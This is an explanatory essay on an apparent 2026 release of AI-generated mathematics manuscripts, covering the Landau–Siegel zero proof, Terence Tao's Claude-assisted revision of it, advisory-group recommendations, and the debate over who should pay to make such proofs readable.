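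As a result, the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10²⁴, that is about 10²¹, or about 5 percent of the primes below x. The full Riemann hypothesis gives a bound of about 10¹². The manuscript also covers all Dirichlet L-functions, so it rules out Landau–Siegel zeros, which would lie very close to 1. Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis superseded it in November.

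The figures above do not apply to this result, because OpenAI said that its standard procedure had not produced it. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that the result needed far more than three hours. It is also well suited to checking in Lean, because the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematical library. This leaves little room for a mismatch between the formal statement and the intended theorem.

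**Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions.** The equation y² = x³ − 2 has the whole-number solution x = 3, y = 5, and also solutions in fractions, such as x = 129/100, y = 383/1000. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide for every equation of this kind whether it has a whole-number solution. The same result for fractions would follow from a suitable formula for picking out the whole numbers among the fractions, but nobody had found one. OpenAI's 62-page manuscript avoids the need for such a formula.

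However, it relies on two other new manuscripts from the same release. A mistake in either could invalidate it, and nobody had confirmed them by 10 October, when Leech and colleagues wrote.

It is harder to establish how much of Barry Simon's list the release covered. Becker and Yang remark that OpenAI had left only a few of the problems untouched. This implies that its manuscripts dealt with most of the list, but the remark doesn't identify which problems. OpenAI's announcement gave statistics on how many problems it had attempted but didn't list the failures.

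### A certified proof that an expert could not follow

Moshkovitz's complaints about the Lean-certified Unique Games manuscript, in the messages that Aaronson published, went well beyond bad prose.

One gap concerned impossibility results, earlier theorems showing that certain methods cannot work. She found that the manuscript names a lot of previous work without discussing why it can be used despite these theorems. If the Lean proof is sound, some part of the argument must avoid the obstacles, but the Lean proof doesn't identify which part. A mathematician who wants to use the same idea on another problem has to find that part.

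The code at the centre of the proof was also unfamiliar. Proofs in this area usually encode each label as a long string of bits, then test the string by reading only a few of them. The standard choice, the long code, has one bit for every yes-or-no question about the label, so ten labels need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 bits. OpenAI's model invented a new code with a recursive construction instead of using the long code or a known shorter version. Moshkovitz called it "some alien craziness" and suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist.

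The citations were often irrelevant and confusing. An expert who meets a strange step can usually go back to the paper it came from and see what problem it was meant to solve, but Moshkovitz had to ask another AI model.

None of this makes the theorem less certain, because each step can be valid without anyone knowing why the proof takes it. A valid proof is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a fast algorithm for Max-Cut can beat 87.8 percent. Moshkovitz wanted to know why the conjecture is true, though she also wrote that there was a lot to learn from the result.

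### Errors and corrections

Most of the manuscripts had no Lean proof, and OpenAI warned in the repository's introduction that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". It withdrew three manuscripts over the sign error and attached an explanation of the gap to each. One of the three was about Weil classes, objects from algebraic geometry, in eight-dimensional spaces.

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. According to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, the changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and an updated reference. A spokesperson told the press that OpenAI welcomed scrutiny, tried to correct errors promptly and withdrew papers it could not repair. The spokesperson described this as the same iterative process that other research manuscripts go through.

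In the first few days, 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4 percent, had known problems. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal for research at the frontier. The number is weak evidence in either direction, though, because hardly anyone had read the manuscripts closely by then, and a correction history includes only errors that someone has found.

The mathematician Sophie Huiberts was much harsher. In *This is normal bad work*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Huiberts (2026) argued that the manuscripts contain errors serious enough for retraction, lack promised computer code, don't attribute ideas properly and are extremely hard to parse. She also objected that OpenAI had split 372 results into 719 files, and that it had published some results that ChatGPT users had already found and were still writing up.

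Some of these charges are better supported than others. Moshkovitz and Calegari independently made the complaints about attribution and readability. For the errors and the missing code, Huiberts links to other people's posts without giving details. She wrote five days after the withdrawals, so she may be including errors that OpenAI had already acknowledged. The slicing is partly defensible, because the separate manuscripts in the Unique Games family prove different theorems by independent arguments, and human authors would probably have split them too.

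### What AGMAI had advised

OpenAI had asked for advice before the release. It approached several mathematicians about an external board, but they decided, with its agreement, to form an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), hosted at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (AGMAI, 2026) names nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood, and states that members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, added that the members had signed nothing limiting their public statements, apart from obvious confidentiality requirements.

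AGMAI surveyed mathematicians, received over 600 replies and published its advice on 29 September. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) first asks AI labs to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, then sets out what they should do if they continue.

If a mathematician understands the result, the advice is to follow the ordinary practice of posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks about it. Becker and Yang's paper is in this category. If nobody understands the result, the advice is for the lab to take on extra duties. The table below compares most of these duties with what OpenAI did or announced.

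| AGMAI's advice | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Called continued testing important |
| Search the literature, credit earlier ideas and follow normal mathematical style | Promised better citations and exposition in future releases |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI lab controls | Used its own GitHub repository, while exploring community-hosted alternatives |
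| For each result, publish the model's name, prompts, reasoning summary, time and cost | Gave an average computing time and ten reasoning summaries, and did not name the model |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Formalized the main results of 300 manuscripts |
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the lab chose them | Reported the number of problems attempted |
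| Fund the work of understanding the results, and let existing nonprofits distribute the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programs |

Leech and colleagues found that prompts, too, accompany only ten of the proofs. *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* (Alonso, 2026) mentions grants and conferences as the kind of financial support AGMAI had in mind. It also reports that the group wanted fair access to the technology, so that mathematics doesn't become a hierarchy of those who have it and those who don't. OpenAI wrote that it was working towards releasing the model.

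The advice OpenAI followed least was AGMAI's request that labs clean up the writing and references themselves before release, rather than leave this to mathematicians afterwards. This was also what mathematicians later complained about most. The request was in tension with another, that significant results be published as soon as possible. The Unique Games manuscript is dated 23 September, six days before the advice appeared, and OpenAI released it a week after the advice. That week was probably enough time to improve the manuscript, since AGMAI had noted that language models make it easy to improve a first draft substantially.

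OpenAI and the Association for Human Mathematics each gave an incomplete account of this advice. OpenAI wrote that it had drawn on AGMAI's recommendations in deciding how to release the results. It did draw on several of them, but it didn't mention that the group had asked it to stop. The association mentioned only that request, called it the central premise of AGMAI's position and accused OpenAI of ignoring it. OpenAI did ignore the request, but it is not among the three principles on which AGMAI based its recommendations. The first of those principles, which the association left out, is that labs with significant results should publish them.

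### Making the proofs digestible

By November some of the proofs had become much easier to read, and the most visible effort had gone into the Landau–Siegel manuscript. Konstantin Kakaes reported on 5 November in Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* that mathematicians were posting ever simpler versions of the manuscript's argument. Ben Green of the University of Oxford obtained one through conversations with OpenAI's Astra and remarked that "no human originality is claimed". Others then simplified Green's version with the help of Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5. One of them, Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto, got the proof down to three pages. He said it became shorter because he was trying to use more elementary tools.

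Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who wrote another of the new proofs, generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks an AI model to explain the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself and asks it questions when he gets stuck. He compared this to asking a human author to explain a paper. Moshkovitz did something similar with the Unique Games manuscript on the first evening, but Kerr and the others published what they had worked out, so the next reader can start from a short proof instead of the original.

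Landau–Siegel zeros are a favorable case, since number theorists had worked on them for decades. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal told Quanta Magazine that the proof affected him more in some ways than the quasi-Riemann result, because it was what he had really tried to do. Many of the other 371 families have fewer interested specialists, so a reader who notices something odd in one may not know whom to ask.

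Seven mathematicians founded the forum MathHelm for this purpose. Its scientific committee, chaired by Xinyi Yuan of Peking University, introduced it on Tao's blog on 13 November, more than five weeks after the release. MathHelm (2026) invites researchers to register under their real names and comment on the correctness, readability or originality of AI-generated papers. They can ask about a single step without judging the whole manuscript. AGMAI had suggested that a repository for such papers should allow comments, and MathHelm provides a separate place for them. The forum takes no position for or against AI, but its rules forbid any organization to train AI models on members' posts.

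## How Tao used Claude on the Landau–Siegel manuscript

The manuscript Tao revised is about primes in arithmetic progressions, which are sequences with a constant step, such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Apart from 2, every prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. Of the primes up to 100, 11 leave 1 and 13 leave 3, and the split gets closer to even as the range grows. A Landau–Siegel zero would make the split extremely uneven for some step, over an enormous range of numbers. For most of a century, number theorists could not rule this out.

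### Characters and L-functions

In 1837 Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet proved that if a and q have no common factor, infinitely many primes leave remainder a when divided by q. He introduced characters to separate numbers by remainder. In *On Siegel Exceptional Zeros and Siegel's Theorem*, Bao and Vo define a Dirichlet character modulo q as a function χ on the whole numbers that repeats with period q, is zero exactly at the numbers that share a factor with q, and always satisfies χ(mn) = χ(m)χ(n).

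One character modulo 4, χ, equals 1 at 1, 5, 9, …, −1 at 3, 7, 11, …, and 0 at the even numbers. For an odd prime p, the expression (1 + χ(p))/2 is therefore 1 if p leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 and 0 if it leaves remainder 3. Summing this expression over odd primes counts only those that leave remainder 1.

Each character has an L-function:

L(s, χ) = χ(1)/1ˢ + χ(2)/2ˢ + χ(3)/3ˢ + …

For the character modulo 4, L(1, χ) is 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …, which equals π/4. Because χ(mn) = χ(m)χ(n), the sum equals a product over the primes, with a factor 1/(1 − χ(p)/pˢ) for each prime p. At s = 1, primes with χ(p) = 1 increase the product and primes with χ(p) = −1 decrease it. Basak (2024) notes in *Some Remarks on Landau-Siegel Zeros* that a key step in Dirichlet's proof is showing that L(1, χ) is not zero. This holds for every character except the principal one, which equals 1 wherever it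 isn't 0 and whose L-function is infinite at s = 1.

L(1, χ) can still be rather small. In one example, q = 163 and χ(n) is 0 if 163 divides n. Otherwise, χ(n) is 1 if n leaves the same remainder as some square when divided by 163, and −1 if it doesn't. All twelve primes below 41 then have χ(p) = −1. Their factors, 2/3 · 3/4 · 5/6 and so on up to 37/38, multiply to 0.243, and the complete L(1, χ) is 0.246.

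This bias also explains why n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39. A prime p below 41 can divide one of these values only if χ(p) = 1, and no prime below 41 meets that condition. The values are all less than 41², and a number below 41² with no prime factor below 41 must be prime.

### What a Landau–Siegel zero would do

A Landau–Siegel zero is an extreme case of the same bias. It is a real number β slightly below 1 at which L(β, χ) = 0, where χ is a character whose only values are 0, 1 and −1. How close β must be to 1 depends on the modulus q of χ. Such zeros exist if, for every positive number c, however small, there is such a character, modulo some q, whose L-function has a zero between 1 − c/log q and 1, where log is the natural logarithm.

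Suppose χ has such a zero. Divide the primes up to x equally among the progressions with step q that can contain more than one prime, and call the result a fair share. Apart from smaller terms, the progression with remainder a then receives

1 − χ(a)/x^(1−β)

fair shares. If β is 0.9999 and x is 10¹⁰⁰, x^(1−β) is 1.023. The progressions with χ(a) = 1, half of the total, would get about 2 percent of their fair share, and the others would get nearly double. The imbalance fades very slowly. Only around x = 10³⁰¹⁰, a number with more than three thousand digits, would the poorer progressions reach half of their fair share.

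Many theorems about primes therefore needed a separate argument for this one case. In 1944 Yuri Linnik proved that there is a fixed number L such that every progression with step q whose remainder shares no factor with q contains a prime no larger than q^L. *An Introduction to Log-Free Zero Density Estimates* sketches the proof but sets Landau–Siegel zeros aside for simplicity.

The zeros would also have had some welcome consequences. A character that equals −1 at nearly all primes in a long range can replace much less regular functions, and it is easy to work with because it is periodic. Roger Heath-Brown used this to derive the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many primes differ by 2, from the existence of Siegel zeros. In *The Hardy Littlewood Chowla conjecture in the presence of a Siegel zero* (2022), Tao and Joni Teräväinen proved a more general statement about patterns of primes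 under the same assumption. A proof that the zeros don't exist leaves these theorems correct but almost empty. Tao was revising a proof that ruled out the main assumption of his own paper, and he knew the subject well enough to check it.

### Why one exception remained

A Landau–Siegel zero very close to 1 would push other such zeros away, an effect called Deuring–Heilbronn repulsion. Suppose two different characters both equal −1 at most small primes. Their product is also a character, and it equals (−1)(−1) = 1 at most of those primes. Its L-function would then have to be very large near s = 1, as the principal character's is, but number theorists have proved upper bounds that rule this out for every other character.

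Repulsion can limit all the exceptions except one. Carl Ludwig Siegel used it in 1935 to show that 1 − β is at least C/q^ε for any positive ε, where C depends on ε. But nobody could calculate C, because the proof uses a bad zero, if one exists, to limit all the others. The constant therefore depends on a zero that nobody has found and that may not exist. Mathematicians call such a result ineffective.

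Because of this, *Proof of Dirichlet's Theorem on Arithmetic Progressions* (vEnhance, 2015) proves that primes up to x fall evenly into the progressions with step q only when q is at most a fixed power of log x. The table gives the rough limit on q for this theorem and for stronger results about zeros, leaving out constant factors and small corrections.

| Result about zeros | Largest step q | Example, x = 10¹⁰⁰ |
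|---|---|---|
| Siegel's theorem | Any fixed power of log x | 53,000, for the power 2 |
| No Landau–Siegel zeros | e^(√log x) | 4 million |
| No zeros with real part above 7/8 | x^(1/8) | 3 × 10¹² |
| Generalized Riemann hypothesis | x^(1/2) | 10⁵⁰ |

### What manuscript 003 proves

OpenAI's manuscript, number 003 in the October release, excludes the remaining exception. For some fixed c, no L-function of this kind has a real zero between 1 − c/log q and 1, whatever q and the character are.

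The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, from the same release, is a much stronger statement and already rules out these zeros, so from the first day manuscript 003 was interesting mostly for its argument.

Number theorists quickly found further proofs of the stronger statement. On 12 October, Thorner (2026) proved a result for all number fields, which are number systems formed by adding solutions of polynomial equations to the fractions. Each has its own version of the zeta function, and *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* shows that none of these has a zero with real part above 1 − 1/6000. Thorner used AxiomProver, an AI theorem prover, to generate the proofs and verify them in Lean.

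The step from Thorner's theorem to Landau–Siegel zeros takes one line. Every character χ that could have such a zero corresponds to a field obtained by adding a square root to the rational numbers, and the zeta function of that field is the ordinary zeta function times L(s, χ). A zero of L(s, χ) just below 1 would therefore also be a zero of the field's zeta function, which Thorner's theorem rules out.

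By 24 October the width of the forbidden strip had grown from 1/6000 to 1/32, in a preprint by Dean Cureton and Thorner that the mathematical physicist John Baez described in a post collected by Planet Musings (2026). Baez also gave an application that combines the quasi-Riemann hypothesis with the absence of Siegel zeros. A simple formula approximates the total number of ways to write the even numbers up to n as sums of two primes, and the new results limit its error. This settles Goldbach's conjecture on average, though not for each even number.

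The speed had a lot to do with how familiar the proof's ideas were. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called the quasi-Riemann proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The proof relies partly on techniques that Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered, so experts who could analyze it were available immediately.

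Tao's post of 19 October, *A sketch of the proof of non-existence of Siegel zeroes*, doesn't rely on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Such a proof has to exclude only real zeros close to 1, for real-valued characters. This is probably why mathematicians could shorten the Landau–Siegel argument so much, in Kevin Barreto's case to three pages, while OpenAI's own simpler version of the quasi-Riemann proof still takes 49.

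### The challenge of the tenth discriminant

The day after the sketch, Tao set his readers a task that would show how the many new proofs differ. It starts from the question of when numbers factor into primes in only one way. Among the whole numbers, 6 factors into primes only as 2 · 3. If we also allow numbers of the form a + b√−5, then 6 also equals (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and factorization is no longer unique. Carl Friedrich Gauss knew nine values of d for which the corresponding system built on √−d keeps unique factorization: 1, 2, 3, 7, 11, 19, 43, 67 and 163. He believed there were no others.

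In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) recounts the history of the hypothetical tenth value. In 1934 Hans Heilbronn and Edward Linfoot used repulsion to show that at most one more value could exist, but their argument gave no upper limit on its size. Kurt Heegner excluded it in 1952 with a different method. In 1976 Dorian Goldfeld found an effective version of Siegel's theorem strong enough to limit d to e⁷⁰⁰⁰, a number with about 3,040 digits, and Joseph Oesterlé later reduced this limit to e⁵⁵, about 8 × 10²³.

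A large tenth value d would imply a Landau–Siegel zero. The classical formula that gives 0.246 for 163 gives L(1, χ) = π/√d for such a d, and somewhat more work gives a zero β roughly 1/√d away from 1. Any effective proof that no such zero exists should therefore also give an upper limit on d.

The relation between d and the zero holds only for large d and only up to a constant factor, so to get a true bound, someone has to calculate that factor and the point from which the relation holds. For a rough estimate, suppose the distance were exactly 1/√d. Thorner's strip of width 1/6000 would then limit √d to 6,000 and d to 36 million, and a computer can easily check every value up to there. This estimate is unreliable, because the same calculation with a strip of width 1/8 limits d to 64, and 67 and 163 are on the list.

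Tao wanted to give this work to AI because it is tedious for people. He asked participants to use an AI tool to extract an explicit bound on d from each new proof, or from a new argument of their own, without Heegner's methods, and to make the bound as small as they could. A low enough bound would give a new solution of Gauss's problem, possibly one clean enough for Lean's standard library. People could also use the bounds to compare the strength of the different write-ups. Two proofs of the same theorem can look equally good on paper, but one might limit d to a few million while the other leaves far too many cases for any computer to check.

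### The repository and its founders

Four people founded oai-math-revised. Abhinav Nellore is at Oregon Health & Science University, Johannes Schmitt is an algebraic geometer, Soledad Villar is an applied mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, and Rachel Ward works at the Oden Institute, a computational science institute at the University of Texas at Austin. None of them is known as an analytic number theorist, and the October release spans most of mathematics, so the project depended on recruiting outside reviewers.

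Nellore and colleagues let prospective reviewers choose from the categories in OpenAI's overview of the release. They also put the collection on an ordinary website, so people who only want to read a revised paper don't have to navigate GitHub.

Pull requests suit small corrections better than complete rewrites. GitHub shows which lines have changed, so a reviewer can concentrate on a single repaired lemma. If someone rewrites the whole proof, nearly every line is different and the reviewer has to read it as a new proof. A rewrite can drop a condition from a theorem or replace a careful estimate with a plausible wrong one, and a language model can do either in fluent prose. Even where OpenAI supplied a Lean proof, it doesn't verify the rewritten text.

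### Tao's two pull requests

According to 36Kr's article of 26 October, Tao submitted his own revision as pull requests 2 and 3, and Claude Code drafted both with the model Opus 5.5. Claude Code is a tool from Anthropic that lets Claude work directly on a folder of files. People mostly use it for programming, but it can also edit mathematics papers, because mathematicians write those as source files too.

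36Kr reports that Tao checked the drafts and added references to work by Banks, by Ben Green and by himself. Missing references were among the most common complaints about OpenAI's manuscripts. Adding them requires knowing which ideas are old and who had them, and judging by the original manuscripts, an expert is a more reliable source for this than a model.

36Kr also reports that Tao changed the author line to "OpenAI (with community contributions)". The new line doesn't name Tao, Claude or the OpenAI model that found the proof. This is modest, but it makes the text harder to rely on than Becker and Yang's paper, whose two named authors take responsibility for all of it. A reader has to check the repository's history to find out who vouches for a particular step.

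The low numbers suggest that Tao was there nearly from the start, since GitHub numbers pull requests and reported problems in one sequence and at most one item came before his. By 36Kr's count, contributors had marked 8 of the first 13 revisions as drafted with Claude Code. Unmarked revisions may also have involved AI, but the marks show that contributors were open about using it and that Tao's way of working was normal in the project.

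Using a competitor's model also made the revision more likely to catch skipped steps that would confuse a human reader, since a model revising its own writing may treat those steps as obvious again. This benefit is probably small compared with Tao's own checking.

### Using AI for understanding

Tao had explained his general aim on 9 October, three days after OpenAI's release, in a public lecture at Caltech. He had planned the lecture more than a year earlier under the title "Machine Assisted Proof", but it changed a good deal after the events of the autumn. In his summary in *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) criticizes an "excessive emphasis" on having AI solve open problems automatically. He would rather see AI tools sustain the mathematical community and the role of mathematical understanding in applications.

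According to one listener's account, also collected by Planet Musings, Tao said that mathematics had gone from a long era in which proofs were scarce to one in which they are abundant. He said that solving problems had only ever been a proxy for the real goal of improving human understanding. The proxy worked well while proofs were scarce, because a person who proved something hard nearly always understood it. A model can now supply a proof without anyone understanding it, as happened with much of the October release.

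The challenge of 20 October follows directly from this view. Tao presented it as a way to use AI to enhance human understanding rather than replace it. AI does long calculations using methods people already understand, and people learn from comparing the results.

The revision is a less clear case. Writing up a proof is one of the main ways mathematicians come to understand it, and according to 36Kr, Claude wrote the first draft. Earlier in 2026, after AI tools had helped solve one of Paul Erdős's problems, Tao wrote that he would still prefer people to write the most essential parts of the final paper, though he could see a case for leaving routine proofs to AI-generated text and Lean code. Unless he rewrote the central parts himself while checking them, the pull requests left more of the writing to AI than he had said he preferred.

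In the same comment, however, Tao gave a good reason for drafting with AI. A readable manuscript normally takes so much effort to write that authors rarely restructure it afterwards, even if a referee would prefer a different structure. A model can quickly produce a whole new version, even when the person directing it didn't write the original. That person can try one version for specialists and another for students, or reorganize the argument around a better lemma, and keep the clearest.

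When an AI drafts the revision, the mathematician's work shifts from composing the text to noticing what is wrong or confusing in it, which requires already understanding the proof. Tao had sketched an argument of this kind on his blog only days before 36Kr reported his pull requests, so he was in a strong position to judge a draft. Someone who hoped to learn the proof by having Claude rewrite it would have a harder time telling a real simplification from a missing step.

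### After the generalized Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, less than a month after the repository became public, Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis made the conclusion of manuscript 003 a minor corollary. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, the same statement for Dirichlet L-functions, and so rules out a real zero just below 1.

The generalized hypothesis also rules out a large tenth discriminant. It implies that L(1, χ) can't fall much below 0.46/log log d when d is large. At Oesterlé's limit of e⁵⁵ that bound is about 0.11, but for a tenth discriminant of that size, L(1, χ) would have to be about 4 × 10⁻¹².

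There is no doubt that the theorem is true, but for now the November proof is close to useless for understanding why there are no Landau–Siegel zeros. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines. He ran four separate machine checks, which all finished without errors, and later checked a shortened version of about 76,000 lines.

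The proof is hard to explain to human readers. Rubinstein used Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini to write a guide to it, restricted to the ordinary zeta function. The guide's second version, of 22 November, has 265 pages and still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Tao wrote that, from a very early look, the Lean proof appears to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a vast set of links between number theory and other fields. A graduate student can read Barreto's three pages in an afternoon, but may need years to learn the background for the November proof.

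The revised manuscript is still useful to readers who want that short route. On his blog, Calegari welcomes the November proof with "Amazing!" and then repeats what he tells his students, that the goal is understanding, not a race to prove something first by pressing buttons (Persiflage (2026), *Initial Thoughts on RH*). If the only goal were to establish that the zeros don't exist, there would have been no reason to revise manuscript 003 even in October, because the quasi-Riemann manuscript already implied it.

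The October methods also still apply to some cases that the November theorem does not cover. Dirichlet L-functions account for the zeta functions of only those number fields with a particularly simple kind of symmetry. For other fields, the strip of width 1/32 that Cureton and Thorner obtained gives less information about the zeros than a Riemann hypothesis would, but Alpöge's theorem as announced does not cover these fields at all. Alpöge expects his method to extend to them with more time.

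## Who should repair a company's AI-written proofs

Tao revised manuscript 003 as a volunteer. When Nellore and colleagues invited other mathematicians to do the same, readers of Tao's blog disagreed about whether anyone should. 36Kr reports that Lior Silberman, a mathematician at the University of British Columbia, argued in the comments that the listed author, in this case OpenAI, is responsible for clear proofs and references and should pay anyone else it wants to do that work.

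### The duty that comes with a theorem

Huiberts had published a fuller version of this argument on Tao's blog twelve days earlier. She wrote that anyone who proves a theorem has to explain at least what they did, including which steps are new and which are well known. They should also look after the literature. If an earlier author explained an important idea poorly, the next author to use it has a duty to explain it better. Journals already enforce this to some extent by sending badly written papers back for revision.

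Huiberts bases the duty on the opportunity to publish. The connection is partly practical, as she shows with an example in *Community and Company*, an earlier version of the post. She and a coauthor wrote a paper on smoothed analysis, which studies how fast an algorithm runs when its input contains a little random noise. They proved better bounds on running times, mostly with ideas from earlier papers, but readers valued how pleasant the paper was to read in a notoriously opaque field. It still gains more citations per year than follow-up work. Yet she writes that without the better bounds, it would have been difficult to justify the time spent on the writing.

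So the reward for a new result helps motivate people to explain it. A company that publishes only the result takes most of that reward and leaves the explaining to people who will get less for it. The company can't easily give the reward back. According to IT之家's *陶哲轩质疑OpenAI公司* (2026), a Chinese news report on Tao's 7 October post, he warned that once someone has publicly solved a problem, it can hardly become unsolved again.

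Becker and Yang did what Huiberts expects of experts who prompt a result. If OpenAI's internal model had disproved Simon's L² conjecture first, they would have had much less reason to write their paper. According to Huiberts, some of OpenAI's other customers lost priority this way.

The best reply is that readers need a clear proof even if the person who should write it never does. Mathematicians have done this work for human authors too. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in three terse preprints in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians spent years writing out the details. But Perelman gave lectures on the proof and answered experts' questions. On 7 October, Tao worried that a company may be unable to explain what its AI has produced or answer questions about it.

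If OpenAI's staff can't explain a proof, they have to find someone who can, and a case from September shows that such a request can draw harsh criticism. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematicians' social network Mathstodon, wrote that OpenAI had offered to let the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster write the article about an AI-generated proof. The user saw this as either laundering the proof or leaving Buckmaster all the work of digesting it. The user called turning more than 100 pages of a model's output into a proper article "a monumental and thankless effort", and argued that OpenAI's employees should do it themselves or admit that they are publishing output they can't appreciate mathematically.

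OpenAI could probably afford to pay for readable accounts of its results. In a New Scientist interview that appears in Chinese in DoNews' *OpenAI又出数学大结果*, Tao said that the company seemed to have spent millions of dollars' worth of computing on a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, to finish ahead of mathematicians who were very close.

### What an unexplained proof costs

The Association for Human Mathematics rejected the idea that mathematicians have any obligation to work on the release. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," it said in a statement. However, mathematicians had posed many of the problems, which complicates this argument.

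Three weeks before the release, Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, wrote in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that a list of open problems is usually an invitation to explore a promising subject, and seldom a call for help. People who accept the invitation benefit from others' guidance, and in exchange they help others understand the solution and pose further problems when they can. Cohn had tried for years to solve the problem that won Maryna Viazovska the Fields Medal, and he regards her success as a gain for him too because it opened up lines of work to which he could contribute. OpenAI took up about 4,000 open problems, then published several hundred answers without most of the explanation that, by Cohn's terms, should come with them.

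Cohn's title borrows the term "technical debt" from programming, where it means the future work that programmers create when they choose a quick, messy solution. The program runs, but every later change takes longer until somebody cleans up the code. The extra time is like interest on a loan. An obscure proof has a similar effect, since each new reader has to decode it.

The harm also extends to people outside mathematics. Cohn argues that the question people bring to a mathematician is often not the one that would help them most, and that finding the better question takes understanding. For example, an engineer who asks whether a fast algorithm can beat 87.8 percent on every Max-Cut problem now knows that the answer is no. But the engineer probably works with one kind of network, and the theorem alone does not show whether those networks are among the hard ones, though someone who understands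 the proof might be able to tell.

Cohn's own example is Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the abc conjecture, which concerns whole numbers satisfying a + b = c. Cohn hasn't studied the proof and assumes for the sake of argument that it is valid. Even so, other mathematicians haven't been able to understand it fully, and it has had little of the impact one would hope for. He concludes that writing down an impenetrable solution is "barely progress at all". That seems too strong for the October release. Thorner extended the quasi-Riemann result to all number fields within six days, so experts could use at least one of the manuscripts almost at once. Cohn's conclusion fits better where the ideas are unfamiliar, as with the new code in the Unique Games manuscript.

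### Whether volunteers pay the debt or take it over

A clear rewrite can greatly reduce the total work of understanding a manuscript. Suppose twenty people each need two weeks to decode it, or forty weeks in total. If one of them spends six weeks writing a clear version and the other nineteen then need two days each, the total falls below fourteen weeks. But the volunteer has worked for six weeks instead of two, and OpenAI, whose manuscript made the rewrite necessary, has done none of the work.

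Soon after the release, the Chinese journalist 吕倩 (2026) wrote in *菲尔兹奖得主陶哲轩点名批评OpenAI* that when a commercial lab publishes hundreds of complex manuscripts at once, the work of checking them, revising them and fitting them into existing knowledge may pass to academics.

If a specialist took two weeks to rewrite each of the 719 remaining manuscripts, the whole collection would take about thirty years of full-time work, or $3 million at $100,000 a year. Leech and colleagues roughly estimate that the computing cost $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, the computing for all 4,000 problems cost between $400,000 and $4 million. So explaining the results properly could easily cost as much as finding them did. The two weeks are only a guess, since a short combinatorial argument may take a day and the 199-page quasi-Riemann proof would take far longer.

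Volunteers don't have to rewrite every manuscript. Programmers leave messy code alone if nobody is going to change it, and some of the manuscripts may never interest a second reader. Others will become obsolete, as the conclusion of manuscript 003 did within a month of the invitation. By 36Kr's count, oai-math-revised had 13 revisions on 26 October, less than 2 percent of the number of manuscripts. A small project can still do a lot of good if it starts with the proofs that people most want to use.

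Free repairs may encourage more releases of the same kind. If OpenAI learns that mathematicians will clean up whatever it publishes, it has less reason to do so itself. Volunteers would then keep repairing old manuscripts while the company released new flawed ones faster. The kind of payment Silberman proposed would help, because each unreadable manuscript would cost OpenAI money.

Cohn says the work is also unpleasant because mathematicians give less credit for polishing a discovery than for making it, even if the person polishing it understands it better. He expects this norm to change, perhaps quickly. Some evidence supports him. Huiberts's readable paper is her most visible work, and Kevin Barreto, as an undergraduate, got attention from Quanta Magazine for a three-page proof of a known theorem. But Landau–Siegel zeros are famous, and a clear rewrite in an obscure field might go unnoticed.

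### Revised proofs as training data

According to 36Kr, another objection in the comments was that proofs revised for free may help train the next models. After a language model has learned from enormous amounts of text, its developers often train it further on pairs of answers in which people have marked one as better. A pull request in oai-math-revised provides nearly the same material, with OpenAI's original text, a rewritten version and a maintainer's decision to accept it. AI companies pay experts to write and grade examples like these. No public evidence shows that OpenAI trains on the repository, but anyone can access the files.

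The revisions may be especially useful because a model could learn from them. A participant in the Lean community's Zulip archive wrote that mathematicians gain skill from working out a proof, and that some of this skill shows in how they present it. They may, for instance, choose a particular order for the parts of the argument or depart from earlier notation. Machine-generated proofs can be entirely correct and still lack this insight, and a good reviser adds some of it.

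Dehaye (2026), in *Who owns the embedding of your mathematics?*, extends this worry beyond unpaid hours to mathematicians' thinking in general. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a text or an idea. Dehaye starts from a warning by the software architect Barry O'Reilly that someone in Silicon Valley will declare a person's cognition to be the same as an embedding and replace the person with it. On this view, a company could absorb a mathematician's judgment and then sell it back to the profession.

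If the objection is meant as a reason not to revise, it is also a reason not to publish. Any proof clear enough for a student is also clear enough to train a model, so keeping such proofs from AI companies would mean withholding Becker and Yang's paper and every other good preprint. Refusing to revise 719 manuscripts would do little to slow the next model, but it would leave human readers with the bad versions. Training on good revisions might even teach models to write the clearer proofs the critics want.

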